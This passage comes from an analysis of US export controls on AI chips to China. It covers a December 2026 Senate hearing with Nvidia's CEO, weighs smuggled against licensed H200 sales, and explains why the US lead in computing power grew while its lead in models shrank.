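Opponents reply that any chip sold to China reduces the American lead. Politicians from both parties now take a hard line on Nvidia. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang that "our national security was jeopardized" by events that included chip smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the nation's expense (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

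The claim is true for the compute ratio, because each chip adds to China's total and, if Nvidia is short of manufacturing capacity, also takes one away from an American buyer. By the formula, the licensed sales in the quarter before Nvidia stopped were worth days of lead, while the shipments in CFR's scenario would be worth months. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in about eight times as much computing power as those licensed sales provided, so better enforcement could protect more of the ratio than refusing a small order.

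The claim is harder to defend for the model gap, because the US lead in computing power has recently grown while its lead in models has shrunk. China's share of the world's computing power fell, and the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the British institute's estimate of the gap for open models fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and Bloomberg Intelligence recorded its smallest gap. Smuggled and rented chips, which some of the compute figures leave out, may explain part of this, but distillation and more efficient designs probably explain more. A country that can copy much of what the leader has learned can catch up in models, at least for a while, even as it falls further behind in computing power.

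Chips still matter. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have come even closer to American models, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that they expect losing foreign capacity to hurt them. But they have come close despite the controls, so a small licensed sale is unlikely to determine how many months ahead American models are. It would help the third kind of lead, because every H200 in China adds slightly to the share of the world's AI that runs on American hardware, even if the model running on it is Chinese.
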